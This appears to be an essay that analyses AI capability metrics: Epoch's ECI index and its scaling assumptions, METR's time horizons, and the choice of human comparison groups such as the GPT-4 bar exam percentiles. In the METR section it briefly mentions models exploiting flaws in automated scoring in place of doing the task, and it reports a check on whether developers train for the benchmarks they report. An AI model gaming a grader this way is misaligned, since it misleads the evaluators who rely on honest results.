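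Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch moves and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

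With the original values for GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Sonnet, one of the old units is worth about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4 scores about 125. The two anchor models have no error bars because Epoch fixes their scores by definition. Every other model's range describes its position relative to those two. A model's score can shift a little when Epoch adds results for other models, since Epoch fits all the results together.

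Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out in November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table adds some earlier models, with 90% ranges where Epoch AI lists them.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
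| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 169 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

The index is abstract, but readers can always convert a gap between models into expected test scores. Fable 5.2 is 5 points ahead of Astra. On a benchmark where Astra scored 50%, Fable 5.2 should score about 74% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI and about 60% if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The formula predicts scores above 99% for both models on ARC-AGI itself, so that benchmark can no longer separate them.

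### How the curve sets the distances

All of these distances depend on $\sigma$, which statisticians call the link function because it links hidden capability to the observed score. The logistic curve is the usual choice, but other curves also rise from 0% to 100%.

The table shows the size of each step between four models that score 27%, 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark, under three link functions. The first step is set to 1 in each row so that the rows are comparable. The clipped line rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The lopsided curve, $1 - e^{-e^x}$, leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly.

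| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Clipped line | 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Lopsided curve | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The order of the models is the same in every row. But with the logistic curve, the last step is almost as big as the one before it, and with the clipped line it is only about a quarter as big. The same four scores can therefore suggest that progress barely slowed or that it slowed sharply, depending on which is used.

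Ho and colleagues tried the clipped line on their full dataset, and it predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve. The clipped line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve for 86.4%, while two other statistical criteria slightly favoured the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters less with many overlapping benchmarks than with a single test, because models in the middle of one benchmark's range help to place models at the edge of another's. Changing the curve would probably preserve the chart's broad upward trend, but it might alter the gap between two neighbouring models.

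There is a deeper problem that more overlap can't solve. Suppose that true capability is $T = e^C$ instead of $C$. Substituting $C = \ln T$ into the formula gives

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(\ln T - D_b)\big) = \frac{T^{\alpha_b}}{T^{\alpha_b} + e^{\alpha_b D_b}}$$

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Four models at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale are at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 on the second. Progress that is steady on one scale is explosive on the other, and no test result could favour either of them.

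$C$ is the scale on which every benchmark is assumed to have the same S-shaped curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Going from 50% to 73% must then take as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark consists of programming tasks, science questions or guessing where someone took a photograph. There is no particular reason to expect this of such different tests. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

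### What Elo and Rasch scales gain

Some scales that use the same mathematics have units with a clearer meaning. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two players, the chance that A beats B, leaving draws aside, is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, with a different unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, both for a beginner playing a weaker beginner and for a grandmaster playing a weaker grandmaster, so equal gaps mean equal odds. Defining a player's strength as $10^{R/400}$ gives a ratio scale. It has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Statisticians call this version the Bradley–Terry model.

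Elo-type ratings require the results of games to be consistent with each other. If A has 2-to-1 odds against B, and B has 2-to-1 odds against C, then A should have 4-to-1 odds against C. The ratings can't describe players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. They also require contests, which AI leaderboards with Elo-type ratings usually get by asking people to vote for the better of two answers. This takes a lot of votes and measures what the voters like. ECI needs no votes and can use existing test results.

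The equivalent for exams is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which every question has the same slope. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, explain why the model has a special status among psychologists. The number of correct answers contains everything the results can reveal about a test taker's ability. Comparisons between two test takers also don't depend on which questions they got. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their chances of answering a question of difficulty $D$, then

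$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} = (C_A - D) - (C_B - D) = C_A - C_B$$

and the difficulty cancels out. A gap of 1 unit always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e$, about 2.7.

ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. The right-hand side becomes $\alpha_b(C_A - C_B)$, so the same gap changes the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks. A lead of 10 ECI points multiplies a model's odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. To get a true Rasch scale, Epoch would have to keep only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and would lose much of its data. Supporters of the Rasch model accept this kind of loss because they want tests that fit the model. Other psychologists prefer to add parameters until the model describes the tests they have.

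Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly, so the gap between test scores and real ability would remain. Chess mostly avoids this problem because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games.

Mokken scaling, at the other extreme, assumes only that more capable test takers tend to do better on every item. It would suit a mixed collection of benchmarks much better, but it produces only a ranking. ECI falls between the two. The distances between its scores tell us more than a ranking would only if its assumption about the curves is roughly right.

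### Benchmarks that follow the models

The assumption about curves is the most doubtful because people keep designing new benchmarks around current models. If progress had almost stopped but each new benchmark detected finer differences than the last, models would still climb from 10% to 90% on every new test, and the headlines would look the same as in a year of rapid progress.

Each benchmark's slope is supposed to account for how widely it spreads models out. If the same models' scores, converted from percentages to log-odds, are spread twice as widely on a new benchmark as on an old one, the fit gives the new benchmark twice the slope and does not raise the models' estimated capability. This works best when many models score well away from 0% and 100% on both benchmarks. Often, though, models are near the ceiling of the old benchmark by the time they start to make progress on the new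 one. The comparison then depends on scores close to 0% and 100%, where the choice of link function matters most.

New benchmarks can also change what the index measures. If most of the recent hard tests are about programming, a model that is unusually good at programming will rise on an index meant to be general, even if its other abilities have barely improved. A similar shift towards reasoning tests might account for part of the faster rise after 2024.

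School testing has the same difficulty. To follow pupils from one year to the next, researchers have to put tests for different ages on a single scale, which they call vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the same pupils can seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older. These researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. Epoch has 41 benchmarks, each counted as a single question, and a few hundred models, most of which have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

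Comparing ECI with plain rank, where the weakest model gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, is a simple check on how much the distances between models contribute. The correlation across models is about 0.97, so a chart of ranks would look much like Epoch's chart. But rank is a bad measure of progress, because a company could raise the top rank by ten by releasing ten tiny upgrades instead of one large one.

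The correlation between ECI scores and their ranks doesn't show that the distances between scores are meaningless. Any set of values that follows a bell curve has a correlation of about 0.98 with its own ranks, and evenly spaced values have a correlation of exactly 1. Heights in centimetres would give a similar result, even though centimetres are a real unit. But the chart's familiar look is not evidence that ECI's distances are meaningful, because a chart of ranks alone would look nearly the same.

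### Epoch's case for a linear scale

Epoch AI says that ECI is linear. In theory, it writes, a 10-point jump should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. This is true by construction in one sense, because a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but an impressive gain in those odds may not be an equally impressive gain in ability.

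Epoch cautions that other important things may not be linear in ECI. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress can appear as a straight line in ECI and an exponential curve in hours.

The better evidence for the index comes from measurements outside it. Ho and colleagues took the models with a METR time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the line on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. When they repeated the test with single benchmarks, the median was 62% among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. So combining benchmarks seems to capture something that most individual benchmarks miss. However, the index and METR's time horizons both rely on fitted logistic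 curves, so the straight-line relation could partly come from the shared method.

The results are also fairly stable. In the 2025 data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted their statistical model 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year. They also compared benchmarks that leading AI companies report with ones they don't, to check whether developers were training for the tests they publicize. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

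These checks make it unlikely that the trend comes from one strange benchmark. They can't detect a distortion that most benchmarks share, and an index rescaled from $C$ to $e^C$ would pass all of them.

In one of the paper's analyses, which included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The jump to GPT-5 was more than one and a half times the jump to GPT-4, though many users had been more impressed by GPT-4. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem a smaller advance, and that sparse data make the older scores unreliable. Both explanations may be true, but a scale that compressed high scores and stretched low ones would also make the jump to GPT-4 the larger one, without changing any predicted test scores.

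### Rankings, specialists and forecasts

Ranking models is the safest use of the index, because it doesn't depend on equal intervals. The Bayesian fit also gives the certainty of each comparison. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A chart-maker could reasonably draw Astra above Fable 5.1 without comment, but should show the overlap with Opus 5.5. These probabilities assume that the statistical model is right, so they don't account for the doubts about its curve and its choice of benchmarks.

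A single ranking can also hide what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. They did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two factors explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability. The second, which the analyst called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

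Some questions about progress need only the order of the models. For example, researchers can estimate how fast algorithms are improving by comparing the training computation used by older and newer models of about equal capability. Any monotonic transformation of the index would leave equal models equal, so the choice of scale hardly matters. Using this method, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a median factor of about 10 a year. The estimates ranged from 2 to 400, mainly because there were few models to compare. Their preferred method, which uses distances on the index, gave a factor of about 6.

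Forecasts depend more on the scale, because people tend to extend whatever looks like a straight line. Ho and colleagues extended their line by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, or around 190 ECI points. They converted this to a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion magnifies small errors, since an extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the time horizon by 45%. The weeks appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, so 17 of them would be more than a year of full-time work.

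So far the forecast has been too low. At 0.55 units a year, the best model in November 2026 should have scored roughly 164 on the ECI. Fable 5.2 scored 174, though the set of benchmarks has changed since the paper. Epoch AI has also estimated a faster trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which implies a score in the high 160s. Fable 5.2 is above that too, but as Bogaart and colleagues note, it is only one data point.

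The index has no built-in human level, so no one can tell from a forecast of 190 when AI will match an expert. Other researchers have tried to supply a human level by entering groups of people as extra test takers. Without one, the easiest forecast to check is a test score. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1. If the best model is at 174, it should score about 35%. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, the best model a year later should score about 69%. That prediction would be the same on the $C$ scale and the $e^C$ scale, as long as the forecaster extended the same curve.

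## Measuring models in hours of human work

METR's chart has a unit that Epoch's index lacks. Epoch works out a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. METR pays people to do its tasks and uses the time they take as the measure of difficulty. A model's position on the chart is therefore a task length in seconds, minutes or hours of human work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its chart ran from GPT-2, with a time horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with about 110 minutes.

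### From timed people to a curve

The original collection had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five show the range:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
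| Write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR gives people and models generally the same instructions, and a program scores the results. For each task, METR calculates the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes 1 hour and the other takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits these times because they tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average.

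A model then attempts each task six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Staff check suspicious passes, because a model sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $t$ is the time the task takes a person.
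- $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.
- $\beta$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The fitted curve is the same logistic curve that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of $h$ as the model's capability and the logarithm of $t$ as the task's difficulty.

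When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives 50%. For any other success rate $p$, the matching task length is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so the 80% time horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(719/70)} \approx 0.6$$

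On an eight-hour task, $(480/719)^{0.6}$ is about 0.79, and $1/1.79$ gives a 56% chance of success. The same calculation works for other lengths:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by about a third. A point at 12 hours on a chart doesn't show that the same model is expected to fail nearly one in five of the one-hour tasks.

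The formula also gives a 99% time horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure is too unreliable to use. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

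### What "12 hours" does not mean

The time horizon describes how long a task takes people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write a whole program in one go.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks as long as its time horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, and its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. Someone choosing work for GPT-5 would gain more from knowing which kinds of task it fails than from knowing its average success rate.

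The length also has to be that of a single connected piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as completing a thousand-hour task. The hours apply to fairly tidy software tasks, and time horizons in other fields can be shorter or longer by orders of magnitude.

### The people behind the hours

METR's contractors are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own employees did the very short tasks, because the usual setup added seconds or tens of seconds to each measured time.

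The contractors know their field but not the particular project. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues gave some of them real issues from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The three models tested on these issues did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 12-hour task would take someone familiar with the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The ratio is rough because the comparison covered only a handful of issues, but anyone who labels a chart "12 hours" should specify that this is the time a newcomer to the project would need.

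Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and two others give up after 6 hours, METR would rate it as a 3-hour task.

Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts because some were poor evidence of how long the work takes. The payment scheme made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up early and move on to an easier task, and some people lacked the right expertise or perhaps got bored. But some people probably failed because the task was hard, and leaving out their attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. This bias lowers the models' time horizons, while the contractors' unfamiliarity with the projects raises them, and nobody knows how nearly the two effects cancel out.

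In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

### How precise the figure is

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of the task families, tasks and attempts, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. The range that contains 95% of the results shows how much the time horizon depends on which tasks are in the collection. For Claude Opus 4.6, that range is 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the staff are serious when they call the measurement "extremely noisy".

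When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests, but attributes only a small part of the differences to it.

In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the most capable models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered some recent time horizons by up to 20%. The time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

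METR then tested other choices that a careful analyst could have made:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published figure after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

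Oddly, the second row shows that better results on short tasks can reduce a model's 50% time horizon, and so lower its position on METR's chart. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy for it. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the short-task failures, the curve can be steeper. The 50% time horizon then drops to 9 hours, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubles to more than 2 hours.

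METR also adjusts for errors in the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. This would exaggerate the time horizons of the best models. METR's correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that the true effect is zero.

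The figure for private tasks is low mostly because it excludes a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. But leaving out about 15% of the tasks cut the time horizon by 40%.

All of these figures fall within the published range of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the reasonable changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably somewhat high.

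Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the sample of people is small and biased and the tasks are unrealistic. His doubts about the sample are a good reason to distrust the exact heights on the chart, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth. GPT-2's 2 seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours differ by a factor of more than 20,000, and no plausible error in timing people is nearly that large.

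### Past the end of the ruler

A time horizon is only reliable if the collection has plenty of tasks that the model fails. None of METR's tasks in early 2026 took longer than about 30 hours. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR warned with the result that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Points in that range show that a model is very capable, but their exact heights mean little.

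Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the model had only "broken" the chart at the arbitrary level of 50%, and that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95%. This is true, and 80% is more useful than 50% for anyone who wants to hand work over to a model. But METR reads the 80% time horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% one. The curve has only two fitted numbers per model, so a change in the results at one end also moves the other end. For recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% time horizon by up to 100% and lower the 50% time horizon by up to 35%.

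Newsroom America reports that the human times for the much longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues are estimates. Longer tasks keep models from passing nearly everything, but they are hard to time. A single 100-hour attempt takes two and a half working weeks, and a good geometric mean requires several people to finish the task.

METR has also tried a measure in money, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI model get the same amount of improvement on an open-ended problem. Models tend to get more improvement than people on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones.

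METR first applied the expenditure horizon to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2 in 82 steps since May 2024. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Much of that time went on ideas that failed. Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

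This measure doesn't need a pass mark, and it includes the cost of running experiments, which hours of labour leave out. But it has been applied to only one contest so far, and the human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. It would also change whenever AI companies changed their prices, even if the models stayed the same.

### Comparing reliability with people's

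The 50% mark does not reflect how often people succeed. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their contractors' attempts and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about 8 hours, because they paid people to spend up to that long on a task. By this comparison, GPT-5 already had a longer time horizon than the contractors.

An alternative measure is the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the contractors. It comes from the point where their two curves cross. One can write each curve as

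$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b\log_2 t$$

with $t$ in minutes. The contractors have $a = 2.55$ and $b = 0.39$, and GPT-5 has $a = 4.1$ and $b = 0.58$. GPT-5 starts out more reliable, but its success falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross where

$$\log_2 t = \frac{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{model}} - b_{\text{human}}} = \frac{1.55}{0.19} \approx 8.2$$

which is nearly 5 hours, or 4.5 with the unrounded values. On longer tasks, the contractors were still more reliable. For models up to late 2025, this crossing point doubled about every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every 7.

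This seems a better basis for a human-equivalence label because it compares the model with what people actually achieved, but it is extremely unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same slope as the contractors, so the denominator is close to zero and the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years.

The result also depends on how well the people did. The fitted human curve gives them a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people succeeded half the time, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall from 845,000 years to 36 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it would fall from more than 7 hours to 39 minutes, which would put that model slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 even though neither model's own results had changed.

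The forecast of when models would be more reliable than people at tasks of every length moved much less, by months, to around the end of 2026. It extends both curves far beyond any task that people or models attempted. With the existing data, the crossing point depends as much on METR's payment scheme as on the models, so the comparison would be worth repeating with people whose pay gave them a reason to keep going.

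### Hours or doublings

METR's curve rises increasingly steeply on a linear axis of hours and is close to a straight line on a logarithmic one. The relationship between human time and difficulty determines which axis shows how capability has grown.

Suppose the time a person needs is

$$t = k \times 2^{D - A}$$

where $D$ is the difficulty of the task, $A$ is the person's ability and $k$ is a constant. Each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time. If the difficulty that models can handle rises by one unit every seven months, their time horizon doubles every seven months, although their ability is rising at a steady pace. The exponential curve would then come from the way people work, not from the way AI improves.

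Reasonable evidence supports a relation of this kind. In psychological tests, completion times usually vary by multiples, and differences in ability multiply the time people take. The times of METR's maintainers and contractors also differed by a multiple. The relation fits everyday experience too. A translator might finish a page of French in half an hour, while a beginner with a dictionary needs three working days, but few people would conclude that the translator is about 50 times as good at French.

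It would also be strange to take hours literally as capability, because the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then count as more progress than everything from the beginning of AI research to Opus 4.5. After the March correction, their time horizons were 293 and 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. On the logarithmic axis, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. At the 80% time horizon, the update is worth about 40% of all earlier progress. The wide error bars for Opus 4.6 make the exact ratio doubtful, but any exponential curve eventually produces steps that are this large compared with all earlier progress.

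The best case for plain hours is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over a 12-hour job may be worth much more than one that can take over a 5-hour job. But the link between hours and economic value is loose. Kwa points out that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because longer tasks can go wrong in more complicated ways and take more human work to fix. He also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

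The logarithmic axis is the better choice for a chart of capability, but its steps are not equal either. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) relaxed this assumption, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Within the flat range, a small improvement in a model will look like a large one on METR's chart.

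Fithian's difficulty scale uses item response theory, so its intervals depend on modelling assumptions too. But those assumptions can't easily account for the flat stretch, because if models do almost as well on 30-minute tasks as on 3-minute ones, most reasonable scales will put those tasks close together.

### What survives the errors

In his January 2026 note, Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the time horizon. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last record. Errors partly cancel in comparisons between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate, but not enough to measure such small differences reliably.

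He stands by the time horizon as an intuitive way to compare models' test results with human work. He is most confident in the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. The paper's projection to month-long tasks depends more on that slope than on any single model's score.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people have little effect on the doubling time. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every time horizon would halve, and the line on the logarithmic axis would move down without changing its slope. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope, but not by much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two compared with the shortest, the true range would be about 12 doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would become about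 7.6.

This defence works for the trend since 2019 but not for a single year. Recent models cover only the top few doublings, where a twofold error matters much more and most task lengths are estimates. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in those estimates could have distorted METR's measure of how much progress sped up in 2025. Timing more people on the long tasks would reduce this uncertainty, but METR would still have to decide whether to time newcomers or experts who already know the project.

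## Choosing which humans to compare with

The hours on METR's chart would shrink if it timed people who already knew the code, and other human labels also depend on who took the test. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so a model with score $s$ has the rank

$$\text{rank} = F_G(s)$$

where $F_G(s)$ is the share of group $G$ scoring below $s$. The score comes from the test, but the chart-maker has to choose $G$, the reference population. Until then, "human level" has no height on the axis.

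### One bar exam score, four ranks

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The model scored 298 out of 400, with 158 for multiple-choice questions and 140 for essays.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the score and changed the group:

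| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI gave no source for its figure, but it matches a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers in February 2021. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 for February and 282 for July.

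No official distribution exists for first-time takers, so Martínez assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6 and estimated its width from pass rates in New York. For the last row, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On his curve, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below the pass mark, so GPT-4's rank among those who passed is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

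His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is the rank his table lists for a score of 300.

The row to use depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 could pass needs no percentile, because 298 is above 270. The last row is the best of the four for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, though it covers people entering the profession, who may be worse at legal work than lawyers with ten years' practice. The February row is hard to defend, because few readers of "top 10% of test takers" would expect most of those test takers to have failed the last time. According to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion.

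The score is also less certain than it looks. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but the researchers who marked the essays did not report using an official marking guide or having any training as bar examiners. The multiple-choice score also changed with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when Martínez just asked it to answer them, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those results rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. This 34-point gap is larger than the 26-point gap between the top and bottom rows of the multiple-choice column.

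### Measuring the chosen group

Even with the right group, the measurement can be poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found that researchers often used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and left out any estimate of uncertainty.

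Some charts use an assumed human score instead of a measured one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes a chart of human and AI scores that puts people at 100% on a set of simulated office tasks and on household chores, on the grounds that people do such things routinely. A note under the chart states this assumption, but people also fail at routine work, just as METR's contractors often failed its tasks.

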